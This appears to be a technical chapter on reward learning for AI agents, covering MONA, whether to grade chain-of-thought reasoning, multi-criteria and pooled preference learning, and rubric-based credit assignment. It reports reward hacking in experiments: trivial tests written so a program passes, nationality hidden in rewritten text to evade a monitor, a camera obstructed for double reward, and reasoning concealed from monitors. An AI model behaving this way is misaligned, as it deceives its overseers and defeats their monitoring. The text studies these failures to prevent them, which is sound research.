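The overseer, who may be a person or another model, bases her approval on how useful she expects the action to be later and must not wait to see how it turns out. The agent can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that she can foresee and finds sensible.

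Suppose an agent writes tests for a program that recognises prime numbers, then writes a program that has to pass them. If the agent tests only 4, 6, 8 and 9, every test is valid, but a program that always answers "not prime" passes them all. The table gives invented rewards for these trivial tests and for thorough ones, which the agent's program passes only 60% of the time.

| | Valid tests | Overseer's approval | Program passes | Ordinary training: total | MONA: score for writing the tests |
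|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Thorough tests | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

With ordinary training, the agent writes trivial tests even though the overseer's approval counts towards the total reward. With MONA, how easy the tests are to pass later doesn't affect the reward for the first step, so the agent writes thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and repeated it ten times for each method. Ordinary training earned higher rewards than MONA, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of high-quality tests, where MONA's programs did much better. A developer who saw only the training rewards would therefore have preferred the worse agent.

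The experiments also covered two other situations. In one, a language model first rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan. The applicant's nationality helped predict the outcome, but a monitor looked for mentions of it in the rewritten text. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in a form the monitor missed. In the other, an agent in a grid world earned a reward for moving a block into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to obstruct the camera's view and collect the reward twice. MONA prevented the undesired strategy in both situations.

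The ordinary agents also received rewards at each step, so step scores alone did not protect against these strategies. The protection came from not counting later rewards toward an action. It disappears if the overseer's approval depends on what happened next. If she approved of the trivial tests after seeing that the program had passed them, the agent would again have a reason to write them. Scores from repeated continuations therefore don't provide this protection, and neither do the scores that OpenClaw-RL takes from a user's next message.

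In MONA, the overseer judges each step before she knows the result, and her approval resembles an estimate of the step's advantage. If her judgments are right, the agent behaves perfectly. If she is wrong about what a step will lead to, the agent adopts her mistake and can't learn from the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues report that the agent improved when the overseer had better foresight, although even noisy approval could work well.

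The drawback is that the agent gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer who scored moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. The harm that AI systems could do in early 2025 was still limited, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for those systems. They regard it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

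MONA also doesn't prevent single actions that fool the overseer, such as a flattering reply. It only prevents the agent from learning to spread such a trick over several steps, so a developer would still need a good judge for each action.

### Whether to grade the reasoning itself

OpenAI has taken two positions on whether training should reward a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which accompanied the release of PRM800K, argued that it should. Rewarding each correct step trains a model to reason in a way people endorse, whereas rewarding the answer may reinforce bad reasoning. The method also improved performance in maths, although safety methods often reduce it. OpenAI said nobody knew whether the result would hold in other subjects.

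In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a contrasting practice, in which automated graders do not see the chain of thought. The case for this practice is that developers also use the reasoning as evidence. For example, a monitor can flag a model that writes that it plans to cheat. If training penalises every such statement, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. Both earn the same reward, so no amount of this training data would favour the first over the second. A drop in suspicious statements would then be very weak evidence that the model had stopped planning to cheat.

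The loan experiment demonstrates this danger on a small scale. The model was penalised for mentioning nationality, but knowing it helped with the decision, so the model learned to hide it in the application it rewrote. Both incentives were necessary for this behaviour. With MONA, a successful decision no longer earned the model a reward for its rewrite, so it had no reason to hide anything there.

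The 2023 position is right that labels on answers can't convey what people want from the reasoning. The solutions with right answers but faulty steps show this, as does R1-Zero's mixing of languages. If a person asked for the reasoning too, as in a lesson or a proof, somebody has to judge it. The premise behind the 2026 practice is also right, in that a text stops being independent evidence of a model's intentions once training rewards it for looking good. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning may not match the computation that produces the answer, particularly where a model might deceive.

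Developers can respect both points by treating the explanation for the user separately from the reasoning that precedes it. Graders judge the explanation, and monitors read the reasoning without affecting the reward. DeepSeek-AI partly did this. Its helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but its safety reward also covered the reasoning.

Reasoning can still be dishonest or unreadable when it is hidden from graders, because a reward for the answer also reinforces whatever text came before it. A developer can watch for these problems by having people read a random sample of the reasoning and compare it with what the agent did. Their verdicts can help the developer decide whether to continue training or release the model. If the developer also uses those verdicts as a reward, the sample loses its value as a check.

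## Handling several criteria in one overall verdict

Someone who reads an assistant's report may care about its accuracy, readability and price, yet give it a single mark. We can model this by giving every step a score on each of d criteria. Adding up the scores along a trajectory gives d returns, one per criterion, which the person combines into one overall verdict. At best, the learner can infer one combined number per trajectory from the verdict, but not which steps or criteria it came from.

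In the running example, suppose the criteria are accuracy and readability, and the person adds the two scores. The four actions have eight unknown scores in total, but the returns of 7, 5, 3 and 1 give only three independent equations, so five numbers remain free. One shifts reward between the two steps, as before. The other four, one for each action, shift reward between accuracy and readability.

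The division of points between criteria makes no difference until the person's priorities change. Suppose she asks for accuracy to count double, and her old verdicts fit two different divisions. In the first, the check's 4 points are for accuracy and the answers' points are for readability. A check is now worth 8 and a short answer still leads a long one by 2, so checking matters four times as much as brevity. In the second, the check's points are for readability, perhaps because citations make a report easier to follow, and the answers' points are for accuracy. Both gaps are now 4, so checking and brevity matter equally.

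### Finding the weights

The problem is much easier if the learner already knows the criterion scores, for example because a program counts factual errors and estimates reading time. Only the criterion weights are then missing, which are numbers that say how much each criterion counts in the sum. With two criteria, the overall return is

G = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂

Suppose that in every compared pair, the first attempt is 2 points better on accuracy and 1 point better on readability, a difference of (2, 1). The weights (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 1) all give it a lead of 2, as do any others with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. More pairs of this kind would not distinguish these three sets of weights, but adding one other kind, with a difference of (1, −1), would. The percentages show how often a Bradley-Terry judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 would prefer the first attempt.

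| Weights | Lead at (2, 1) | Preferred | Lead at (1, −1) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 73% | 1 | 62% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 73% | −2 | 27% |
| (0.5, 1) | 2 | 73% | −0.5 | 44% |

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, formally state the requirement that the differences in criterion scores span all d dimensions, meaning that every change to the weights must alter the lead in at least one pair. They prove that on the order of d · log(1/δ) / ε² comparisons are then enough to find the weights to within a multiple of ε, with probability δ of failure. Doubling the number of criteria therefore about doubles the number of comparisons needed.

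The paper presents this as a way to recover hidden criteria, but the proof uses the differences in criterion scores as inputs to the fit, so it applies only when the learner already has those scores. The proof also leaves an important constant unspecified. For example, if 999 pairs in 1,000 differ by (2, 1) and one differs by (1, −1), the data formally span both dimensions, but nearly all the comparisons are wasted.

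Pairs can span all the dimensions without containing a trade-off. For example, a pair that differs by (1, 2) would also separate the three candidates, which predict that the judge picks the first attempt 62%, 88% and 78% of the time. But the first attempt is better on both criteria, so a careful judge prefers it whatever positive weights she uses. The learner would have to infer the weights from how often she picks the second attempt by mistake, and would need the right model of those mistakes.

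When one attempt is more accurate and the other more readable, an evaluator's choice shows how she weighs the two criteria. Suppose she never errs. If she prefers an attempt that is one point more accurate but one point less readable, she gives accuracy more weight than readability. If she rejects an attempt that is one point more accurate but two points less readable, she gives accuracy less than twice the weight of readability. A pair that differs by two points in accuracy and three in the opposite direction in readability would then halve the remaining range. Whoever collects the comparisons should therefore include real trade-offs.

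Ordinary data may contain few of them, since a better assistant tends to do better on everything. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) generate them deliberately. They train a navigation robot whose policy takes the weights as an input, so a user can change the robot's behaviour without retraining it. While a child sleeps, the weights might be 0 for speed, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for safety. For a user in a hurry, they might be 1 for speed and 0 for the other two.

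To find a user's weights, Hwang and colleagues ask her to compare two groups of trajectories, each group produced with its own weights. One group might be consistently careful and the other consistently fast, which makes the trade-off easier to see than in a single pair of trajectories. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. In their tests with people, comparing groups was 17.8% more effective than comparing single pairs.

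Their formula for single pairs has no sensitivity β and requires the weights to add up to 1, which can distort the fitted weights. Suppose a careful judge has a sensitivity of 5 and true weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At (1, −1) the lead is 0.2, and she prefers the first attempt 73% of the time. With the sensitivity fixed at 1, only a lead of 1 explains that figure, so the fit returns the weights (1, 0), as if she ignored the second criterion. Fitting β along with the weights avoids this, as long as the data contain more than one kind of pair.

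### Where weights fail

Suppose three reports score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on accuracy and readability. Many people would choose the third, because the first is unreadable and the second is wrong. But a weighted sum with positive weights w₁ on accuracy and w₂ on readability never ranks the third report first. If accuracy has at least as much weight as readability, the first report's total of 10w₁ is at least 5(w₁ + w₂), which is more than the third report's 4(w₁ + w₂). If readability has more weight, the second report's total is higher than the third's for the same reason.

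Fitting weights to such a person's choices can give absurd results. She prefers the third report to each of the others, so its leads over them, 4w₂ − 6w₁ and 4w₁ − 6w₂, should both be positive. But they add up to −2(w₁ + w₂), so they can't both be positive unless at least one weight is negative. If negative weights aren't allowed, the best fit sets both weights to zero, which would mean she cares about neither criterion. If negative weights are allowed, the best fit makes both negative, which would mean she prefers reports that are wrong and unreadable.

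Tchebycheff scalarization describes her better. It rates each option by its largest weighted shortfall on any criterion, measured from the best score available on that criterion, and the option with the smallest such shortfall wins. With equal weights of 1, the three reports' largest shortfalls are 10, 10 and 6, so the third report wins.

A rule that judges an attempt by its weaker criterion has to use the totals for the whole attempt, which makes training harder. Suppose one step scores (4, 0) on two criteria and the next scores (0, 4). The totals are (4, 4), so a person who goes by the weaker criterion gives the attempt a 4, but taking the weaker score at each step and adding them up gives 0.

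Whether the third report is a sensible choice depends on whether averages matter. An assistant that tosses a coin between the first two kinds of report averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both criteria. A policy is Pareto optimal if it can't be improved on one criterion without loss on another. Always writing the third kind of report is therefore not Pareto optimal if the coin toss is allowed and only averages count. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that in a finite task where policies may randomise, linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal average. Someone who reads a hundred reports and cares about their average quality could accept the coin toss, but someone who needs one report could not, because it would be either wrong or unreadable.

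### Letting the person decline to choose

A person might refuse to rank an accurate, unreadable report against a readable, wrong one. Drago and colleagues treat such comparisons as evidence of a conflict between criteria, though researchers commonly discard them as mistakes. Their judge sees two trajectories and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be compared.

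A small improvement can help distinguish two equally good reports from two that cannot be compared. If the reports are equally good, correcting one more error in the first should make it the better one. If they cannot be compared, the person judging them may still be unable to choose after the correction.

Drago and colleagues cite psychological evidence that declining to choose can be reasonable. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found in 2022 that people who may defer choose more consistently than people who must choose. However, Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer more when the options are similarly attractive. A judge may therefore say "cannot be compared" when "equally good" would be more accurate, or when the question is unclear. The model assumes she says it because the options conflict.

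For each pair, let δ₁ to δ_d be the differences between the two attempts on the d criteria, in units that already include the weights. The model uses two summaries of them. S is their sum, and D measures how unequal they are:

D = √(Σᵢ (δᵢ − S/d)²)

Each answer gets a score h, and its probability is exp(h) divided by the sum of exp(h) over all four answers. The table gives the scores and resulting probabilities for four pairs, using a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the values Drago and colleagues chose for a simulated judge.

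| Answer | Score h | (4, 4) | (4, −4) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | S/2 | 94% | 5% | 17% | 51% |
| Second is better | −S/2 | under 1% | 5% | 17% | 1% |
| Equally good | a | 5% | 13% | 48% | 19% |
| Cannot be compared | cD + b | 2% | 78% | 17% | 29% |

The numbers a and b describe how readily the judge calls two attempts equal or incomparable in general, and c describes how sensitive she is to conflict. With only one criterion, D is always zero, and if she also always picks one attempt over the other, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

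In the last column, the first attempt is better on one criterion and no worse on the other, yet the model predicts "cannot be compared" 29% of the time, because unequal differences affect D even when they don't conflict. Drago and colleagues can at least make "first is better" the more likely of the two answers in such cases, but this requires c to be below 0.71 with two criteria and between 0.31 and 0.61 with three. With four or more criteria, no value of c meets all their requirements.

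### Why the fit gets harder

Fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards is a convex problem, so a program that keeps moving downhill will not get stuck short of the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no sensible model of the four answers is convex in the differences between attempts. They call a model sensible if "cannot be compared" is the most likely answer when the criteria conflict strongly in either direction, "equally good" is most likely when the attempts do not differ, and a clear preference is most likely when one attempt is far better on every criterion.

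The proof follows a straight line from an extreme conflict in one direction, through a pair without differences, to an extreme conflict in the other. At both ends, "cannot be compared" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability is above 1/4. Its negative logarithm, which the fit minimises for that answer, therefore levels off at both ends. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so the probability of "cannot be compared" would be constant along the line. Drago and colleagues show that the other three probabilities would also be constant, with "equally good" at zero. This contradicts the requirement that "equally good" be the most likely answer in the middle.

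The learner can tell from the answer "cannot be compared" that the criteria conflict, but not which attempt is better on which criterion. It has to guess this for every such pair, and the guesses must be consistent with one another. With two criteria, a program can go through all the consistent sets of guesses, solve a convex problem for each and keep the best result. The number of these sets grows only polynomially with the amount of data if the number of features describing an attempt is fixed.

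Nobody has found an efficient method of this kind for three or more criteria. A downhill search may stop at a fit that is not the best one. The bound on its error then includes a term that is proportional to how often the judge answers "cannot be compared" and does not shrink with more data.

### What the four answers determine

Even a perfect fit cannot distinguish two sets of criteria that give the same S and D for every pair, because the probabilities depend on the criteria only through those two numbers. Drago and colleagues prove that unlimited answers about sufficiently varied pairs determine S exactly. The answers determine D only up to an unknown factor, because doubling every D and halving c leaves the probabilities unchanged.

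The pairs must be more varied than they would need to be for learning the weights of known criteria. If k features describe each attempt, the data must include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, which is 325 for 25 features. The data must also include the same kind of difference in two sizes. Otherwise the learner can't tell a judge who is sensitive to conflict from one who often declines to choose.

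With two criteria, S and D determine both differences but not their order, so the learner can't tell which criterion is which. A person can usually tell by looking at them. The learner also can't determine the scale of the conflict unless c is known.

With three criteria, the answers leave far more undetermined. Suppose the first attempt leads by (3, 0, 0). Then S is 3 and D is √6, the same as for a lead of (−1, 2, 2). In the first case the attempt is at least as good on every criterion, but in the second it is worse on one. The learner can make this switch for every pair at once by replacing each difference with twice the pair's average difference minus the original. This only swaps the criteria when there are two, but with three it creates new criteria that explain all the answers equally well. Infinitely many other rotations and reflections do the same.

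Drago and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with a simulated judge and an agent on a 5 by 5 grid. With two criteria (reaching a target cell and staying near the top row), a fit to 5,000 comparisons recovered both patterns well. When they added a third criterion, avoiding cells next to obstacles, the fit assigned part of the obstacle penalty to the other two and gave the top-row criterion a positive reward at the target. The judge's answers came from the model itself, so the experiment doesn't test how people answer.

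All of this assumes that the learner knows how many criteria there are. The developer can ensure this by telling the judge which criteria to use beforehand. Finding the smallest number of criteria that explains a set of answers is computationally intractable in general.

### Which policies are still Pareto optimal

A learner can assign weights to the criteria it has inferred and find the best policy for those weights. If the inferred criteria are mixtures of the true ones, that policy might not be Pareto optimal on the true ones. Drago and colleagues prove the conditions under which it is. The table covers the case where the weights add up to 1, the fit is perfect, and c is set to at least its true value. Distances are straight-line distances from equal weights.

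| Number of criteria | What stays unknown | Guaranteed Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A constant | The best policy |
| 2 | Also which criterion is which, and the scale of the conflict | The best policy for any positive weights |
| 3 | Also rotations and reflections | The best policy for weights less than 0.41 from equal |
| 4 or more | The same as for 3 | The best policy for weights close to equal (less than 0.29 for 4 criteria, 0.11 for 10) |

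The best policy for equal weights is safe in every row because it depends only on S. With three criteria, weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), at a distance of 0.22 from equal weights, are also safe, but weights of (1, 0, 0), at 0.82, are not. Under the switch described above, an agent that maximises only the first inferred criterion gives the true criteria weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so it would deliberately harm the first true criterion.

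With three criteria, no other policy can be better on all three at once by more than a quarter of the largest range of any criterion, even for the most extreme weights. Drago and colleagues don't give a limit for four or more criteria.

This list of safe choices may be incomplete, even if every policy on it belongs there. If the learner sets c too high, it underestimates the conflict between the criteria, and the policies it finds all lie closer to equal weights than it estimates. A person choosing among them would never see the more extreme options.

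### Assuming that she weighs the criteria silently

Cherukuri and Lala avoid these difficulties by assuming that the person always applies fixed weights to the criteria before she answers, even if she couldn't state the weights. The learner then needs only two possible answers, the fit is convex, and the result is a single best policy. Their problem is easier partly because the learner is given the criterion scores, which Drago and colleagues' learner has to infer.

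The learner may infer weights that the person doesn't have. Suppose she can't compare two reports that differ by (4, −4) on two criteria, but has to answer and picks at random. The learner infers that the criteria have equal weight. If she also picks at random when the difference is (6, −4) or (4, −6), only weights of zero fit all three results. The learner would then conclude that she hardly cares about either criterion, when she may care so much about both that she refuses to trade one for the other.

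A developer can check for this by improving one report slightly and asking her again. With equal weights of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, moving from (4, −4) to (6, −4) should raise the share of choices for the first report from 50% to 73%. If the share stays at 50%, fixed weights describe her choices poorly.

The right assumption also depends on how the agent will be used. An agent that must act without consulting anyone needs some way to resolve conflicts between criteria, and explicit weights at least let people inspect how it does so. If the person can choose among finished policies, it is safer to record that she couldn't compare two attempts and offer her several Pareto-optimal policies.

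### Pooling verdicts from different people

Most datasets combine the verdicts of many people, who may each have clear preferences but weigh the criteria differently. Suppose 60% of judges care only about accuracy and 40% only about readability, and none of them makes mistakes. They compare three reports:

| Judges | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, accuracy only | 5 | 4 | 3 |
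| 40%, readability only | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average return | 3 | 6.4 | 3.8 |

If the data contain only comparisons of A with B, A wins 60% of them and gets the higher fitted reward, even though B's average return is more than twice A's. This is because the majority's slight preference for A outweighs the minority's strong preference for B.

In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell study hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the judge was or which criterion she used. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning combines the verdicts by a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines an option's Borda score as its average chance of beating an alternative drawn from the data.

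Adding report C to the comparisons reverses the ranking of A and B. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its average is 70%. B now gets the highest reward, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody likes C best. The ranking depends on which alternatives are in the data, and collecting more comparisons doesn't change that.

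In this example, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons predicts that judges choose B over A 58% of the time, but 60% of them chose A. Comparing predicted and observed frequencies for individual pairs can therefore show that a single reward doesn't describe every judge's preferences.

The result about Borda counts assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to rate every option independently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that real data are sparse and real models have to generalise, which obscures the Borda rule. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that, under the ideal conditions, pooling at least respects unanimity, in that if everyone prefers one trajectory to another, the fitted reward ranks it higher. But Drago and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ge and colleagues that Bradley-Terry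 learning can violate even unanimous preferences, so developers shouldn't assume that pooling will respect them.

*Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the result, points out that pooling also rewards strategic answers. If the majority in the example falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and A ranks first again.

Several methods keep the disagreement visible. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) estimates a range of possible values for each option instead of one number. A wide range can signal hidden context, and a cautious developer can use the range to avoid options that might be very bad for some people. The paper leaves open when the estimated range is accurate. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that are Pareto optimal across groups.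 In the example, this rules out C, which both groups like less than B, but it doesn't decide between A and B.

Another approach is to fit a separate reward for each type of person. *MiCRo* (2025) does this with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. However, anonymous comparisons of two options may not reveal the types. Suppose half of one population ranks three reports in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, half the people rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish them.

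*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the general result that identifying hidden types requires rankings of at least three options. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that such ternary preferences are necessary. In the example, one ranking of all three reports is enough to tell which population a judge belongs to. Recording which judge gave each answer would also help, because a judge's answers about the three pairs together form a ranking.

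### Separating people by their behaviour

A recording of someone's actions contains many choices by the same person, so it can reveal her type more easily than one comparison. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer separate weights for each type from a mixed set of recordings that don't show who made them. Their program starts by guessing each type's weights. It calculates how likely each recording is to come from each type, then refits each type's weights, counting every recording in proportion to that likelihood. It repeats these two steps. It also looks for places that everyone avoids and treats them as forbidden to all.

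They tested it on 20 simulated trajectories across a grid, half from a traveller who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Water was forbidden to both. The program recovered each traveller's liking for one terrain and dislike of the other. It also correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it wrongly marked some ordinary cells that neither traveller had visited, because the data were too sparse to distinguish forbidden cells from those the travellers had no interest in visiting.

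The evidence that there were two types is weak. Over 50 repetitions, allowing two types instead of one raised the average log-likelihood of a trajectory from −203.732 to −203.699, which makes each trajectory about 3% more probable. Shah and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant, but it totals only about 0.7 for 20 trajectories. A common rule of thumb is that each added parameter should raise the log-likelihood by at least 1, and the second type adds five parameters (four weights and a population share). A developer who didn't already know that there were two travellers would have had little reason to assume it.

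That matters because the program needs the number of types in advance. If the number is too low, it merges people with different priorities into one distorted set of weights, and if it is too high, it splits people who want the same thing.

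## Collecting separate judgments by criterion and by step

An overall verdict combines a person's opinions on several criteria, which the learner then has to separate. A developer can avoid much of this work by asking about each criterion separately, for the whole attempt or for every step. But the person then has more questions to answer, and her answers still don't show how much one criterion matters compared with another.

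### What each question determines

Suppose the assistant looks up the bridge's opening date in three steps. It searches an archive, reads the person's private messages for a hint, and writes the answer. The table shows how many points each step is worth to her on two criteria.

| | Accuracy | Privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches an archive | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reads her messages | 1 | −4 | −3 |
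| Writes the answer | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole attempt | 6 | −4 | 2 |

The learner is trying to infer six numbers, one for each of the three steps on each of the two criteria. If it has only a single overall score of 2, five of them are still free to vary. If it has an overall score for each step (2, −3 and 3), three are still free, because it can't tell, for example, whether the person disliked the second step for being inaccurate or for being intrusive.

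Her totals for the two criteria, 6 and −4, don't complete the table. The row and column totals would be the same if the search had gained 6 points for accuracy and lost 4 for privacy, and reading the messages had lowered accuracy by 3 without affecting privacy. An assistant trained on that version to protect her privacy would stop searching the archive but keep reading her messages. Ruling out that version requires asking about one criterion at a particular step, such as whether the search intruded on her privacy. Once the totals are known, such answers about two of the steps determine the rest of the table.

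Real judges don't score every criterion on the same scale. Suppose a judge gives an attempt's three steps 4, 2 and 6 marks for accuracy and records one breach of privacy. If each accuracy mark adds a points to her overall score and a breach subtracts b points, an overall score of 2 means that 12a − b = 2. Both a = 0.5 with b = 4 and a = 1 with b = 10 satisfy this equation, but an overall score for a second attempt can determine the values. If the second attempt has no breach and gets 10 accuracy marks and an overall score of 5, then a = 0.5 and b = 4.

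| Her answers | What the learner still can't tell |
|---|---|
| One overall score | How it divides among the steps and criteria |
| An overall score for each step | How each step's score divides between the criteria |
| Marks for each criterion | Which steps earned them, and what a mark is worth |
| Marks for each criterion at each step | What a mark is worth on each criterion |
| The same marks, plus overall scores for both attempts | Nothing, in this example |

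### Setting the exchange rate

Comparisons by criterion have no common unit either. Suppose she prefers one attempt to another 88% of the time on accuracy and 73% of the time on privacy. The log odds are about 2 and 1, but the difference in accuracy may not matter twice as much to her, because she may just be better at spotting inaccuracies. Each criterion has its own unknown sensitivity β, and therefore its own unit. If she compares only whole attempts, her comparisons also leave a separate constant and potential shaping undetermined for each criterion.

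Suppose her preferences between gambles are consistent, both overall and on each criterion, and she is indifferent overall whenever she is indifferent on every criterion. Then, by a theorem of Harsanyi's that Pitis (2023) restates in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, her overall value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the criterion values. Her preferences on the separate criteria don't determine the weights, because even choices between gambles don't fix the unit in which each criterion's value is measured.

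The developer therefore needs some overall verdicts, but far fewer than if they were the only evidence, because the verdicts only have to determine one weight per criterion. Hwang and colleagues used overall comparisons to fit the weights for their navigation robot. They also inferred weights from demonstrations, and from written instructions that ChatGPT translated into numbers using six examples. Of the three methods, comparisons worked best.

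### Criteria that the result doesn't reveal

The result usually shows whether an answer is correct, but often not whether the steps taken were permitted, what they cost, or whether they were honest. As with the private messages, collecting more labels on the answer alone can't reveal this. Showing the judge the record of the attempt can, as can having a program extract the relevant information from it.

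Each criterion needs different evidence. For cost, a single total is enough, and a program can get it by adding up the receipts. Permission depends on the order of events, since deleting a file is acceptable only after the person has agreed to it. The situation therefore has to include whether she has agreed, or a step reward would assign the same number to deletions made before and after her agreement. To check honesty, a judge has to compare what the assistant claimed with what it had done by then. For example, an assistant might report halfway through that all tests pass but run them only later, so its final report would be true even though the earlier one was not.

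Collecting separate judgments does not necessarily require a label on every step. A judge can read the whole record and give one verdict per criterion, such as "acted without permission at some point". With enough varied attempts, the learner can infer which actions cause that verdict, though it does not have to if the judge names the step.

Such lapses can be common. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) study agents in AppWorld, a simulated environment of nine apps. Of 720 attempts by an untrained model, 82% failed a criterion against printing passwords and other secrets. An agent can print a password and still complete its task.

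### Reward models for different kinds of error

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2024) collected separate judgments of how helpful and how harmful a chatbot's replies were. A reward model was fitted to the helpfulness judgments and a cost model to the harmfulness judgments. People also marked each reply as safe or unsafe, which gave the cost a zero point that comparisons alone can't provide. Training then maximised the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, so the developers had to choose that limit instead of deciding how much helpfulness should offset a given amount of harm. A limit on the average is weaker than a ban on unsafe replies, because nine replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, even though the tenth may do serious harm.

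Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark faulty passages in long answers and name the type of error. Their reward models scored relevance for short stretches of text, factual accuracy for sentences, and completeness for the whole answer. A missing fact has no location in the text, so only a label on the whole answer can record it. The developers still had to choose the weights for combining the scores.

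### Rubrics that name the responsible steps

Labelling each of ten steps on six criteria takes 60 judgments. With a rubric, a list of criteria that an attempt can pass or fail, a judge can instead give six verdicts on the whole attempt and name the steps responsible for each.

DRACO, which Gandhi and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a language model (GPT-5.4) as the judge. The judge writes criteria from the task's instructions and adds more after reading each of six attempts at the task. It then merges them into one list, and the method drops any criterion that all six attempts pass. The judge marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps behind its verdict. With p passes and f failures, an attempt's reward is

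R = (p − f) / (p + f)

The method then calculates A, the number of standard deviations by which R lies above or below the average of the six attempts. Ordinary training of this type would apply A equally to every token of the attempt. DRACO instead divides it among the steps. The quality Qⱼ of step j is the share of the criteria citing it that the attempt passed, and steps without a citation get the average quality. The step's weight wⱼ is Qⱼ if A is zero or positive, and 1 − Qⱼ if A is negative. Each token in the step then receives

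aⱼ = A · N · wⱼ / (nⱼ · Σₖ wₖ)

where nⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and N is the number in all steps. A positive aⱼ makes the tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Dividing by nⱼ prevents a step from gaining influence by being long. Summed over all tokens, the values come to A · N, the same as in ordinary training.

Suppose the judge applies three criteria to the attempt in the first table. The judge passes the attempt on "gives the right date", citing all three steps, passes it on "names a source", citing the writing step, and fails it on "leaves private messages alone", citing the reading step. The reward is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. The table shows what each token receives if every step has 100 tokens.

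| Step | Quality | If the attempt beats its group (A = 1) | If it falls behind (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches an archive | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Reads her messages | 0.5 | 0.6 | −3 |
| Writes the answer | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

The same intrusion is therefore encouraged among weak attempts and strongly discouraged among good ones. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately never give a step the opposite sign from its attempt, so that a mistaken judge cannot turn credit for a good attempt into blame. This means the worst a bad step in a successful attempt can receive is zero.

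The formula for R also determines how criteria trade off against each other, because it weights them all equally. An attempt that intrudes on her privacy but passes the other nine criteria scores 0.8, while one that respects her privacy but fails two of the ten scores 0.6. Splitting a criterion into two would double its influence, so the judge's instructions forbid overlapping criteria.

Those instructions also tell the judge to put results first and to leave out "good process" that has no clear link to them. The judge still wrote some criteria about conduct, including seven versions of one about exposing secrets. But a person may object to an intrusion even if it never affects a result. A developer who wants to respect that objection should add a criterion about intrusions by hand and decide how much it counts.

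### What DRACO's results support

Gandhi and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B with different rewards on 90 AppWorld tasks. Only one was rewarded using the unit tests that measured success. The table shows the share of test tasks each version completed, split into 168 ordinary tasks and 417 harder ones that include unfamiliar apps.

| Reward in training | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
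| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| Unit tests on the result | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Fixed rubric, credit by step | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| Rubric written for each task | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| Rubric written for each task, credit by step (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% |

Rubrics worked about as well as checking the result, so they are useful where no program can do that check. Dividing the credit among steps added 3.2 points on ordinary tasks when the rubric was specific to the task, but only 0.8 with the fixed rubric. Part of this difference comes from the formula, which gives all steps the same weight, regardless of the citations, if an attempt passes every criterion or fails every criterion. This happened in 76% of attempts with the fixed rubric, because the model soon passed nearly every criterion in that rubric, and in 48% with DRACO.

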